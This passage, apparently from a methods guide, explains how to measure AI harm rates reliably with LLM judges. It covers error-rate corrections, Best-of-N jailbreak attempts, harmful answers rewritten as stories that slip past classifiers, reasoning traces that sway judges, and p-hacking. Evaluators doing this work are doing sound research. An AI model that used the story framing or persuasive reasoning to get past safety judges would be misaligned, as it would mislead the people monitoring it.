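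Published error rates can also mislead readers who don't check the denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 3.7% for its judge, calculated as a share of all 270 responses. The usual definition counts only the responses that people considered safe, and the other published figures imply a rate of about 13% on that basis.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by J or, equivalently, by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. J and balanced accuracy don't depend on how common harm is. To estimate a single model's harm rate, though, an evaluator needs sensitivity and specificity separately.

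### Correcting the score

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the misclassification formula for the true rate. This gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the judge that reported 14%, the corrected rate is 0.04 / 0.8 = 5%, which matches the true rate. To estimate the judge's error rates, people have to label some of the responses themselves. Sensitivity is estimated from the responses they label harmful, and specificity from those they label harmless.

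That estimate is also uncertain. Suppose the judge flags 42 of 300 responses as harmful, and people have separately labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses, of which the judge graded 90 in each group correctly. The uncorrected interval is 14% plus or minus 3.9 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a variance formula that makes the corrected interval 5% plus or minus 8.5 points, cut off at zero. The uncorrected interval is narrower because it ignores the judge's errors.

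Most of the extra width comes from specificity, because 100 labels give its value only to within about 6 points either way. Dividing by J then increases every error by a quarter. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest a small pilot to decide which kind of response needs more labels. With 1,000 harmless responses instead of 100, the margin falls to 5.4 points.

The judge may not be worth using. If people had graded 200 random responses from the chatbot, those labels alone would have given an estimate of 5% plus or minus 3 points. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which a corrected judge gives a better estimate than human labels alone, given the same number of human labels. For a true rate of 5%, the judge's sensitivity and specificity must both be about 96% or higher, even if it can grade unlimited responses. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote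 for the better of two responses, met the condition for any true rate.

Rogan-Gladen is attractive because one set of labels can serve for many models, but this works only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. In Fiedler's biology example, correcting with shared labels made the comparison worse. The correction put Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind, when Gemma was really 4.8 points ahead.

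Another correction uses precision:

true rate = observed rate × precision / recall

Multiplying the flagged rate by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back the harmful responses the judge missed. In the 14% example, precision is 4.5 / 14, or 32%, so the corrected rate is 14% × 0.32 / 0.9, or 5%. People can estimate precision by labelling a random sample of flagged responses. To estimate recall, they also have to label unflagged responses, and when harm is rare they may read hundreds before finding one the judge missed.

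Gao suggests multiplying the measured rate by precision alone. For the HarmBench classifier, which misses little, this lowers the rate from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it would leave the rate at 8%, and Gao warns that the shortcut doesn't correct for low recall.

Precision measured on one model does not apply to another, even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. With both at 0.9, precision is 79% for a model with a true harm rate of 30%, but 32% for a model with a rate of 5%, because the safer model produces more harmless responses that the judge can flag by mistake. If a defence cuts the harm rate from 30% to 5% and the evaluator measured precision only before adding it, the corrected rate afterwards would be 12%, and the evaluator would understate how well the defence works. The same error can occur with a single model when the mix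 of prompts changes.

Prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo's software uses, corrects the judge's rate by its average error on a human-labelled sample, without separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the judge flags 14% of 1,000 responses. People label 200 of the 1,000, chosen at random, and find 11 harmful (5.5%), while the judge flagged 30 of the same 200 (15%). The judge's rate is 9.5 percentage points too high on this sample, so subtracting 9.5 points from 14% gives a corrected rate of 4.5% for the full set.

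A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human figure of 5.5% and gives the judge's grades less weight when they track the human labels poorly. With a true rate of 5% and a judge that is 90% sensitive and specific, the margin of error is about 4 points for the basic method, 3 for the 200 human labels alone, and 2.7 for PPI++. The judge's other 800 grades therefore add about as much precision as 50 more human labels would. If half the responses were harmful, they would add as much as about 210. A judge therefore saves more human work when attacks often succeed than when the model is nearly always safe.

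Evaluators need separate human labels for correcting the score and for improving the judge's prompt. Arawjo advises at least 30 labels per model or condition. That is too few for rare harms, because 30 responses at a 5% harm rate contain one or two harmful ones on average. In a paired comparison, people should label both models' responses to the same prompts.

Separate labels for each model protect against errors that differ between models, but they can't make a poor judge precise. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but estimated its lead at 14.9 and 13.7 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler advises evaluators to publish sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and to make weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

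### How false alarms add up over many attempts

When one flagged response in N attempts counts as a failure, making more attempts raises the chance of a false alarm as well as the chance of finding a harmful response. If the judge wrongly flags each harmless response with independent probability f, a model that never responds harmfully will still fail with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

| False alarms per harmless response | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
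|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 92% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

Real errors tend to cluster on certain requests, so the error rate grows more slowly as attempts increase. If the judge always misjudges the same 5% of requests and no others, the rate stays at 5% however many attempts there are. Missed harm matters less with more attempts, because a judge that misses one harmful response has more chances to flag another.

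*BARC-Bench* has a mild version of this problem. Its main score counts a task as safe only if the judge passes all five attempts, so a judge with a 5% false-alarm rate would fail nearly a quarter of the tasks that a model always handled safely.

The effect can be much larger for Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and keeps a response that a judge flags. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, it had the highest attack success rate, but the lowest after they multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision.

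That correction is rough because it assumes each success rests on a single flagged response. If 22% of flagged responses are truly harmful, as in their labelled data, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful is 53% with three flagged responses and 92% with ten. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. Beyer and colleagues recommend that people check the flagged responses, especially for attacks with many attempts. Checking removes most false alarms and takes modest effort when few responses are flagged, but it can't find harmful responses that the judge missed.

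### When the human labellers disagree

All of these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but human labellers often disagree with each other. The two labellers in *SalamahBench* disagreed about the safety of 204 of 1,440 responses, or 14%. The two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* agreed with a κ of 0.69. A judge that agrees with one person 86% of the time may therefore do as well as a second person.

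Some disagreement comes from careless mistakes, which extra labellers can correct. If the true harm rate is 1% and a labeller wrongly marks 2% of harmless responses as harmful, the labelled harm rate will be about 3%. With a majority vote of three labellers who make these mistakes independently, the error falls from about 2 percentage points to about 0.1. Labellers should also work without seeing the judge's verdict or knowing which model wrote the response, as they did for *SARSteer*.

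Other disagreements are about what counts as harm, and a vote only hides them. Schwinn and colleagues told labellers to mark a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would fail in practice. Someone who asked whether the response would help a criminal would mark fewer responses as harmful.

Arawjo notes that prediction-powered inference can tolerate noisy labels but cannot create agreement where none exists. The corrected score estimates what these labellers would have found under the rule used to combine their labels, so changing the rule changes what is being estimated. An evaluator can show how much the rule matters by reporting the harm rate twice, first counting a response as harmful if either labeller marks it harmful, then only if both do. For the labelled responses in *SalamahBench*, the two rates would be 14 percentage points apart.

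## Do answer length, tone and visible reasoning sway a judge?

We call a judge biased if its verdict changes when the harmfulness of the response does not. For example, the book-club chatbot could reply "The gardener did it" or "I'm so sorry, I really shouldn't say this, but the gardener did it." Both replies give away the same spoiler, so a judge that flags the first and passes the second is biased by the apology.

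Chatbots differ in style, so a judge that is lenient towards apologies will make the more apologetic chatbot look safer. Researchers test for this bias by altering one feature of a set of responses, such as tone or length, while keeping the content the same, and comparing the judge's verdicts on the two versions. Comparing the long responses in a dataset with the short ones is not enough, because they usually differ in content too.

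The effect of a bias also depends on the judge's task. In absolute grading, the judge marks a single response as harmful or not, and evaluators calculate a harm rate from these verdicts. In pairwise grading, it picks the safer or better of two responses, or calls a tie. An apology can easily decide a comparison between two nearly equal responses, yet make no difference to an absolute verdict on a plainly harmful response. Much of the evidence on bias comes from pairwise grading, so its percentages do not measure errors in a harm rate.

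### Apologies and tone

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges on pairwise safety comparisons, using 4,606 responses to 576 prompts on misinformation, toxicity, self-harm and two kinds of sexual content. One test paired each response with a copy that added only an opening apology and a claim to be unable to answer, so the right verdict was a tie. Nine judges favoured the apologetic copy, by net margins (wins minus losses) of 39 to about 98 percentage points. Command R favoured the original by 49 points, and only Command R Plus called nearly every pair a tie.

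These margins are so large partly because the apology was the only difference between the two texts. In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant paired responses from two different models and added the apology to all of one model's responses. This changed the model's win rate by at most 15 points, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and by 10 points or more with five of the 11 judges. A 15-point shift would still turn an even contest into a 65% win rate for one model. Adding a fake citation instead lowered the win rate by up to 8 points, and a friendly closing offer of further help barely changed it.

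Checking a judge against human labels may not reveal whether apologies sway it. The judges that agreed most often with people were not consistently the least affected by them. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that if 80% of the safe responses in a validation set contain an apology, high agreement cannot show whether the judge recognises safety or just apologies. A judge that recognises just apologies would misjudge a model that apologises and then complies. A majority vote of three judges, chosen partly because some of their biases ran in opposite directions, was more robust than most single judges, but apologies still swayed it.

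For absolute harm grading, the best evidence comes from Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*. They took 100 responses that people had already labelled, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. A person then labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels, and agreed with them at least 99% of the time. The harmfulness had therefore hardly changed, but some of the judges missed many more of the harmful responses:

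| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The percentages are false-negative rates, the share of harmful responses that the judge passed. With 50 harmful responses, the HarmBench classifier's rise of 24 points amounts to 12 responses. The formula for separate samples, which is conservative here because the responses are matched, still gives a 95% interval above zero, about 8 to 40 points. WildGuard's rise is five responses, too few to be significant by the exact coin-toss test.

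Storytelling also reduced the HarmBench classifier's false alarms from 11 to 7. In total, the classifier flagged 55 of the 100 original responses and 39 of the stories. A chatbot that answers in stories could therefore score 16 points better than one that gives the same information plainly. Llama Guard 3 missed no more harm in the stories than in the originals, but its false alarms rose from 6 to 9.

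### Longer answers

A response can be longer because it contains more content or because it uses more words for the same content. *Penalizing Length* (2025), on automatic scoring of translations, treats these as separate effects to test. A safety judge shows length bias only when the extra words alone change its score, since added content, such as ten more steps in a set of dangerous instructions, may well make a response more harmful.

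To isolate the effect of length, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had Command R lengthen responses without changing their meaning. When the judges compared each response with its longer version, seven of the 11 favoured the shorter one, by up to 25 points. But in comparisons between different models, the added length never moved a win rate by more than 2.5 points, so length alone had little effect on which model these judges called safer.

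Judges of general quality behave differently. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so an unbiased judge scores zero.

| Judge | Preference for the padded answer |
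|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Llama and Gemini Pro clearly rewarded padding. Claude penalised it, but by a margin of only six pairs, which would be statistically significant only if Claude had called the other 44 pairs ties. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so that the longer version was better. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so the judges that rewarded padding could also recognise a more complete answer.

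Formatting had an even larger effect. Four of the five judges preferred answers with markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) to plain prose with the same content, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored only +0.10. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs.

These were pairwise judgments of quality, so they do not show that markdown makes a harmful response look safe. In the absolute test by Eiras and colleagues, bullet points changed each judge's false-negative rate by at most 2 points. The direction of the length effect varies between judges and tasks, so an evaluator can't correct for it without testing the specific judge.

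### Adjusting for length

Some evaluators adjust for length with a regression. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025), on getting models to write to a set length, uses a version adapted from AlpacaEval, an automatic test of how well models follow instructions. In words, the equation is

judge's score = baseline + effect of the method + effect of the model + (effect per word × number of words) + error

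After fitting the equation to all the responses, the evaluator sets the length term to zero. The equation then predicts how the models would differ if their responses were equally long.

Suppose one chatbot's harm rate is 10 points higher than another's and its responses average 100 words longer. If a regression finds that each extra 100 words adds 4 points, the length-adjusted gap is 6 points. That is the right estimate if the judge flags long responses just for being long. If the judge flags them more often because they contain more harmful content, the right estimate is still 10 points. The regression gives the same result in both cases because it contains no information about why length and score are related.

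Adjusting safety scores for length can remove the whole difference between models, since refusals tend to be short and compliant answers long. Suppose every refusal has 30 words, every harmful response has 400, and the judge makes no mistakes. One model complies with 20% of requests and another with 10%. Length then predicts every verdict, so the regression attributes the whole effect to length and shows no difference between the models, although one gives twice as many harmful responses as the other.

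Human labels can separate the two explanations. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected human ratings of 5,364 answers from nine models and had the same nine models rate them as judges. This was absolute grading of quality, on prompts chosen to avoid harmful requests. The judges gave longer answers higher ratings. The regression then included the human score as well as length:

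judge's score = baseline + (weight × human score) + (effect per unit of length × length) + error

The full version also has terms for judges that favour their own answers or those of related models. With the human score included, the association between length and the judges' ratings effectively disappeared. The judges rated longer answers higher because people also thought those answers were better, so correcting for length alone would have removed a real difference in quality.

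If human raters also favor long answers, their scores will include that bias, and this method's length term will not show it. The method also requires human labels for the responses in the regression.

An evaluator with labelled data can also compare error rates directly, without the regression. For pairwise judges, *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer, minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A harm judge could be tested in a similar way, by comparing its sensitivity on long and short harmful responses, and its specificity on long and short harmless ones. Neither comparison isolates the effect of length as well as a rewriting test does, because a long harmful response may also be more blatant.

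### When the judge can see the reasoning

A reasoning trace is often much longer than the answer that follows it, and it gives reasons for that answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested whether seeing the trace changes a judge's verdict on the answer. The questions came from two factual datasets (Natural Questions and HotpotQA) and two maths datasets (GSM8K and MATH-500), with up to 500 from each. Three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers. Ten judges then graded the answers one at a time, once without the trace and once with it.

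The judges graded each answer on its own as correct or incorrect, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepts. The table shows pass rates, the share of answers graded correct, for five of the judges on Natural Questions. Only the correct answers should pass, which were 23.2% of Qwen3 8B's answers and 46.4% of DeepSeek-V3.1's.

| Judge | Qwen3 8B, answer only | Qwen3 8B, with trace | DeepSeek-V3.1, answer only | DeepSeek-V3.1, with trace |
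|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.8% | 88.0% | 46.6% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8% | 93.2% | 61.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% | 52.8% | 91.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 35.4% | 46.0% | 95.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% | 48.8% | 69.8% |

All seven of the judges that Tu and colleagues class as weak, including the first two in the table, passed more of Qwen3 8B's answers when they could see its reasoning trace, while the three strong judges passed fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the trace to find mistakes, and its agreement with the true answers rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. However, it also rejected 44% of the correct answers, up from 9% without the trace.

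The strong judges were much less discerning with DeepSeek-V3.1's traces. GPT-4o accepted 17% of that model's wrong answers without the traces and 87% with them, while Claude's rate rose from 12% to 63%. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when it leads to a wrong answer. Using a stronger judge is therefore not enough of a safeguard when the model under test is also strong.

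The effect is easy to miss when most of the answers being judged are correct. On GSM8K, where 94% of Qwen3 8B's answers were correct, the trace raised Qwen3 8B's agreement as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%. But with the trace it passed 99% of the answers, so it was right about as often as a judge that passes everything. On a set of 140 competition maths answers, half of them wrong, the trace lowered the same judge's agreement from 67.9% to 57.9%.

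Part of the effect comes from how smoothly the trace reads. On a separate sample of questions, Tu and colleagues inserted a few true but irrelevant facts, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of Qwen3 8B's traces. The answers did not change, but the share that GPT-4o accepted as judge dropped from 48.6% to 18.4%, and the share that Qwen3 8B accepted dropped from 91.0% to 61.0%. The same facts had less effect at the end of the trace. Replacing them with false statements usually lowered pass rates a little further.

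Traces might sway a judge of harmfulness in the same way, but this is an inference. The effect could be smaller, because a judge may lack the facts to check when Toyota first came to the United States but can usually detect instructions for a crime. Traces could also shift verdicts in either direction. A trace that discusses safety rules at length might make a borderline answer look responsible, while one that discusses how to carry out the request might make a proper refusal look harmful. In related work on AI agents, *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that judges of task success changed their verdicts when only the agent's stated reasoning changed.

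### Which text to grade

This matters most when an evaluator compares a model with its reasoning switched on and off. If the judge is given everything the model writes, the text with reasoning on is longer, often includes remarks about policy and safety, and sometimes contains harmful details that the final answer leaves out. The difference in scores then combines a change in the model's behaviour with a change in what the judge read.

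Suppose the book-club chatbot reasons, "They want to know who did it. It was the gardener, but I mustn't reveal that," and then answers, "I'd hate to spoil it for you." Only a reader who sees the reasoning trace learns who did it.

In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) graded reasoning traces and answers separately for 15 reasoning models, with about 41,000 prompts per model. Two judges scored each text from 1 to 5 on 20 safety principles, and a text counted as harmful if their average score on any principle was 4 or more. The paper calls a response a leak if only the trace is harmful and an escape if only the answer is harmful. In one leak, a model considered poisons, doses and ways to avoid detection before refusing to help.

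| Text graded | Cases that count as harmful | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | Both harmful, or escape | Does a user who can't see the trace get a harmful response? |
| Trace alone | Both harmful, or leak | Does the model write harmful material while reasoning? |
| Either one | Both harmful, leak or escape | Is there harmful material anywhere in the output? |

Whether we score the answer, the reasoning trace or both can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a chatbot without reasoning gives away the ending on 24 of 300 prompts, or 8%. With reasoning on, the ending appears in both the trace and the answer on 12 prompts, only in the trace on 18, and only in the answer on 6. The harm rate with reasoning is then 6% counting answers, 10% counting traces, and 12% counting either one. Reasoning has made the chatbot safer for readers who see only its answers but less safe for those who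 also see its traces.

When a product hides its reasoning traces, the answer alone is the right text to grade for a claim about what users receive. Grading the answer alone is also the only option that gives the judge the same kind of text whether reasoning is on or off. If the judge grades only the trace, there is nothing to compare it with when reasoning is off. Counting harm in either the answer or the trace gives the judge two chances of a false alarm when reasoning is on, but only one when it is off. But if the product shows its traces, or stores them where other people or programs can read them, grading the answer alone misses harm that someone could see.

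In Li and colleagues' results, the average trace score was worse than the average answer score for all 15 models, but the largest gap was only 0.0278 on the 5-point scale. Each average covers 20 principles, most of which are irrelevant to a given prompt, so a small gap can include serious cases. A jump from 1 to 5 on a single principle raises a prompt's average by 0.2, so such jumps on about one prompt in seven would produce a gap of 0.0278. Much milder differences on many more prompts would produce the same gap, so the average can't show how common severe leaks are.

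Judge error might also contribute to the gap between traces and answers. The two differ in length and tone as well as content, and Li and colleagues did not hold the content fixed. They compared the judges with three people on 80 samples, and the judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. But 80 samples are too few to rule out that judge error differs between traces and answers by enough to produce gaps this small.

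When a judge sees the reasoning trace and the answer together, rather than grading each separately, the trace can influence its verdict on the answer, as it did for Tu and colleagues' judges. An evaluator who wants to grade the answer should therefore remove the trace first. Even then, reasoning may have changed the answer's length, format or tone, and a judge that reacts to those features will still be biased.

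### Does reasoning make the judge less biased?

Tu and colleagues tested judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first, so their results don't show whether a judge that reasons first would resist a persuasive trace.

The evidence for reasoning judges comes mostly from pairwise tests, in which the judge chooses between two answers. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared small Qwen3 models as judges with reasoning on and off. They added distractions, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer, and measured how consistent the verdicts remained. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, averaged about 91% consistency with reasoning and 85% without. When another model padded the worse answer, the figures were 83.5% and 73.9%, but this test included no safety questions.

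Soumik found a similar but partial benefit in judgments of quality. Asking judges to work step by step lowered Claude Sonnet 4's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. No method in the study reduced every judge's preference for padding.

On safety questions, clear instructions helped more than reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter judge in Jayarao and colleagues' study picked the better response 84.2% of the time with a plain prompt, 87.7% with reasoning, and 95.3% with a rubric and no reasoning. The rubric described what a correct refusal contains and told the judge to penalise hedging and unnecessary refusals. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was too weak for the task even with reasoning or the rubric, and scored below 50% on safety in all three conditions.

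For absolute harm grading, reasoning has a drawback that average accuracy does not show. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested safety classifiers with reasoning on and off, on prompts and responses from several public datasets. They recorded the probability the classifier gave to the word "Unsafe", not just its verdict, so they could set a stricter threshold for flagging a text as unsafe.

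Reasoning improved average accuracy at the default threshold. But when the threshold was raised until the classifier wrongly flagged no more than 1% of safe texts, a version of Llama 3 8B trained for the task caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with no extra training, caught 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it.

The cause is overconfidence. As a classifier reasons, its probabilities move towards 0 or 1, even when it is wrong. In one example, reasoning raised the probability that a safe text was unsafe from 9% to 99%. If many safe texts end up near 99%, the threshold has to be even higher to pass them, and most unsafe texts then fall below it too. Without reasoning, mistakes tend to have moderate probabilities, so a strict threshold removes them more easily.

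Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful and the Llama classifier keeps its average error rates. At the strict threshold, it would raise about 10 false alarms with or without reasoning, but it would catch 20 harmful responses without reasoning and only 7 with it. At the default threshold, the classifier with reasoning would catch 38 harmful responses but raise about 145 false alarms. The strict threshold is therefore most relevant when harm is rare or when one flagged response among many attempts counts as a failure.

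Chegini and colleagues also tried to keep the benefits of judging both with and without reasoning. On one dataset, telling QwQ-32B, a reasoning judge, to flag a text only if it was at least 90% certain raised its detection rate from 21.5% to 40.1% at a 1% false alarm rate. Averaging the probabilities from the two modes generally matched or beat the better mode alone, but they tested this on detecting made-up facts in answers, not on detecting harm.

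A judge can also become more accurate without becoming less biased. None of these three studies used a reasoning judge to repeat the test in which harmful responses were rewritten as stories, so it is unknown whether reasoning would have helped the HarmBench classifier's successors catch the 12 extra responses it missed.

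## How many comparisons and flexible choices create false findings?

Suppose the book-club publisher tries 20 small changes to the chatbot, none of which has any real effect on spoilers. A test at the 5% level correctly finds nothing 95% of the time, so 20 independent tests all find nothing with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The publisher therefore has a 64% chance of at least one false positive, which here means a significant difference where none exists. For m independent tests,

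probability of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95ᵐ

The chance of at least one false positive is 23% for five tests and exceeds 50% at 14. About half of false positives point towards fewer spoilers, so the publisher has a 40% chance of finding at least one change that seems to help.

Real tests are rarely independent. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Four models make six pairs, and the formula for independent tests gives a 26% chance of at least one false positive. The simulated rate was 19% because the pairs share models. The average number of false positives is the number of tests times 0.05 whether or not the tests are independent, so 60 tests produce three on average (*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, 2026).

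### Counting the tests in a results table

Suppose the publisher builds a spoiler guard and compares four chatbots with and without it. The results table covers three prompt sets, five genres and two judges, for 4 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 120 comparisons. If the guard does nothing, about six will be significant at the 5% level, and about three of those will favour the guard. Since both judges grade the same responses, false positives will often come in pairs, and the second judge will seem to confirm the first.

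Rankings involve even more tests, because K models make K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Arawjo gives the example of a developer choosing among eight models and five prompts, which makes 40 combinations and 780 pairs.

A correction for multiple comparisons should also count the tests that researchers leave out of the paper. *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics package, ranks nine models and highlights the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking, but it corrects for all 36 possible pairs. After the correction, three of the eight gaps are not significant.

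### Three corrections on the same eight p-values

Suppose the publisher tests the guard separately in eight genres and gets these p-values. The other columns show the limit each p-value has to meet under three common corrections.

| Genre | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.002 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| Thriller | 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
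| Horror | 0.020 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| Fantasy | 0.022 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| Romance | 0.029 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| Historical | 0.045 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| Western | 0.210 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| Comedy | 0.640 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, six genres are significant. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, and only crime remains significant. The correction works because the chance of at least one false positive in eight tests is never more than the sum of the chances for each test, whether or not the tests are independent.

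Holm's method goes through the p-values from smallest to largest, compares each with 0.05 divided by the number of tests left, and stops at the first failure. Crime and thriller pass, and horror fails. This procedure keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%. Suppose the guard has no effect in three of the genres. When Holm's method reaches the first of those three, at least three tests are left, so the limit is at most 0.05/3. The chance that any of the three p-values is that small is at most 5%. Any result that passes Bonferroni also passes Holm's method.

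Benjamini-Hochberg sets a limit for each p-value by multiplying 0.05 by the p-value's rank and dividing by the number of tests. It then finds the lowest row in the table whose p-value meets its limit, and accepts that row and every row above it. That row is romance, so five genres pass, including horror, although horror's p-value is slightly above its own limit.

Bonferroni and Holm keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Benjamini-Hochberg instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false positives among the findings over many repeated studies. It therefore does not guarantee that any of these five findings is real.

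Statistical software usually reports adjusted p-values, which can be compared directly with 0.05. The Benjamini-Hochberg adjustment, as given in *Incoherent Values?* (2026), multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, divides by its rank, and uses the result from a later row if that is smaller. Horror's result is 0.053, but fantasy's is 0.044, so both get 0.044. Holm's adjusted values never fall from one row to the next, so horror, fantasy and romance all get 0.12. In *evalci*, the three gaps that failed all had an adjusted p-value of 0.065 for the same reason. Equal adjusted p-values do not mean that the evidence was equally strong.

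The choice of correction for multiple comparisons can determine whether a paper has a significant result. *ProactBench* (2026), which studies whether models offer help beyond what the user asked for, correlated one of its measures with six existing benchmarks across 16 models. Three of the six correlations were significant without correction and under Benjamini-Hochberg, but none was significant under Holm.

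### Matching the correction to the claim

If the publisher names one comparison in advance and bases the safety claim on it alone, no correction is necessary. If a significant result in any of the eight genres would have led to the same announcement, Holm is the right choice, because one false positive would make the announcement false. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for leads, where the publisher will retest the five genres anyway and can accept losing one. A claim that the guard works in every genre also needs no correction, because it requires a significant result in all eight.

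Correcting for multiple comparisons makes a claim such as "no genre became significantly less safe" easier to report, because the stricter threshold makes real declines harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) notes this risk for its own 16 corrected tests. Showing that nothing got worse requires an equivalence test.

### What a correction costs

A stricter significance threshold requires more prompts to detect the same difference. The table applies the Bonferroni correction to a comparison of two models with true harm rates of 20% and 12%, each tested on a separate set of prompts.

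| Comparisons | Threshold for each | Prompts per model for 80% power | Power with 326 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 326 | 80% |
| 8 | 0.0063 | about 530 | 53% |
| 40 | 0.0013 | about 690 | 34% |
| 780 | 0.00006 | about 970 | 12% |

The number of prompts needed grows slowly with the number of comparisons, and 780 comparisons need only three times as many prompts per model as a single comparison. But an evaluator who can't get more prompts loses statistical power quickly as the number of comparisons grows. Kotawala calculates that the Bonferroni correction multiplies the required sample by 2.11 for 40 comparisons, and that the Holm correction never requires a larger sample than Bonferroni. In Kotawala's 40 comparisons of small open models, correcting for multiple comparisons raised the number of unresolved gaps from 11 to 14.

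### Choices that nobody counts as tests

A correction for multiple comparisons can only cover the tests that someone counts. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, describe p-hacking as adjusting an analysis until the result is significant. An evaluator chooses a subset of prompts, a judge, a threshold for calling a response harmful, a seed, a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and a point at which to stop collecting data. With two defensible options for each of these six choices, the published paper shows only one of 64 possible versions of the evaluation.

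An evaluator can reach a false finding without running all 64 or intending to mislead. After a disappointing result, they may look for a bug, find a questionable setting and change it, though they would not have looked if the result had been good. Even an evaluator who chooses the settings before seeing any results can happen to pick ones that produce a false finding. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which covers research that uses models to label text, defines this risk as the probability of a false conclusion when a researcher picks at random from reasonable configurations.

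If an evaluator tests for significance after each of five equal batches of prompts and stops at the first significant result, the false positive rate rises from 5% to 14%. Some methods allow stopping at any time without this increase, but Kotawala found that they multiply the required sample by 2.15 for a set of about 12,000 questions. In the earlier example with 60 prompts that could go either way, publishing the best of five seeds would lower the reported harm rate by about 1.5 points on average.

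The wording of the judge's instructions can greatly change a model's measured harm rate. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a judge prompt with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to grade the same responses from six models to 400 HarmBench requests. Depending on the prompt, DeepSeek V3's harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. Most of the variation came from surface wording, such as calling the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist". The variation was largest for copyright requests.

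DeepSeek V3 had the highest harm rate under all 12 wordings, so a large difference between models can hold regardless of the wording. Smaller differences did not hold, and GLM-5 looked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under some wordings and safer under others. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which wording is most accurate, and a developer could have defended using any of them.

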